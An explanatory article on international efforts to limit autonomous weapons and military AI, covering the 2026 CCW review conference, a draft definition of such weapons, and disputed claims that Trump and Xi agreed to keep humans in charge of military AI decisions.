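The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states banned blinding lasers, make decisions by consensus. Before their seventh review conference in Geneva in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, called for negotiations to produce a draft treaty on autonomous weapons in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

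On 21 November, the conference agreed that a group of government experts will write an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number of supporters at 98, but JURIST says this count includes states that are only open to negotiating such an instrument. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the reluctant states included countries that have the technology.

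Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. The delay could matter a great deal if armies depend on these weapons by 2028. But a treaty without the United States and Russia might repeat the history of the landmine ban, so keeping them in the talks has some value.

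The experts have made progress on wording. A draft their chair circulated in March covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. This definition is much broader than China's because it includes weapons that an operator can still switch off. The hardest disagreements are about what people must do. During the same session, the American delegation opposed the phrase "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead, but a rival would find it very difficult to verify good faith.

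### What Trump and Xi agreed

The best example so far of China matching an American limit on military AI involves nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024, an American official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control such decisions, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. China may have wanted the limit anyway, and nobody announced a way to verify it. Russia was not part of the statement.

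The understanding between Trump and Xi is much less clear. In September 2026, the White House said the two countries would start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the presidents had also agreed on a channel for AI safety.

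Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions, and it presents this call as Xi's view rather than an agreement. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

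The claim that Trump and Xi agreed on military AI comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described their talks on CNBC the next day. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

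Bessent's words also support two very different limits. Lawder and Chiacu reported that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. Taken literally, this would go further than Directive 3000.09 and rule out missile defences that fire automatically. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both countries could keep that promise while their drones chose individual targets and their software wrote the target lists, as long as a person had ordered the operation.
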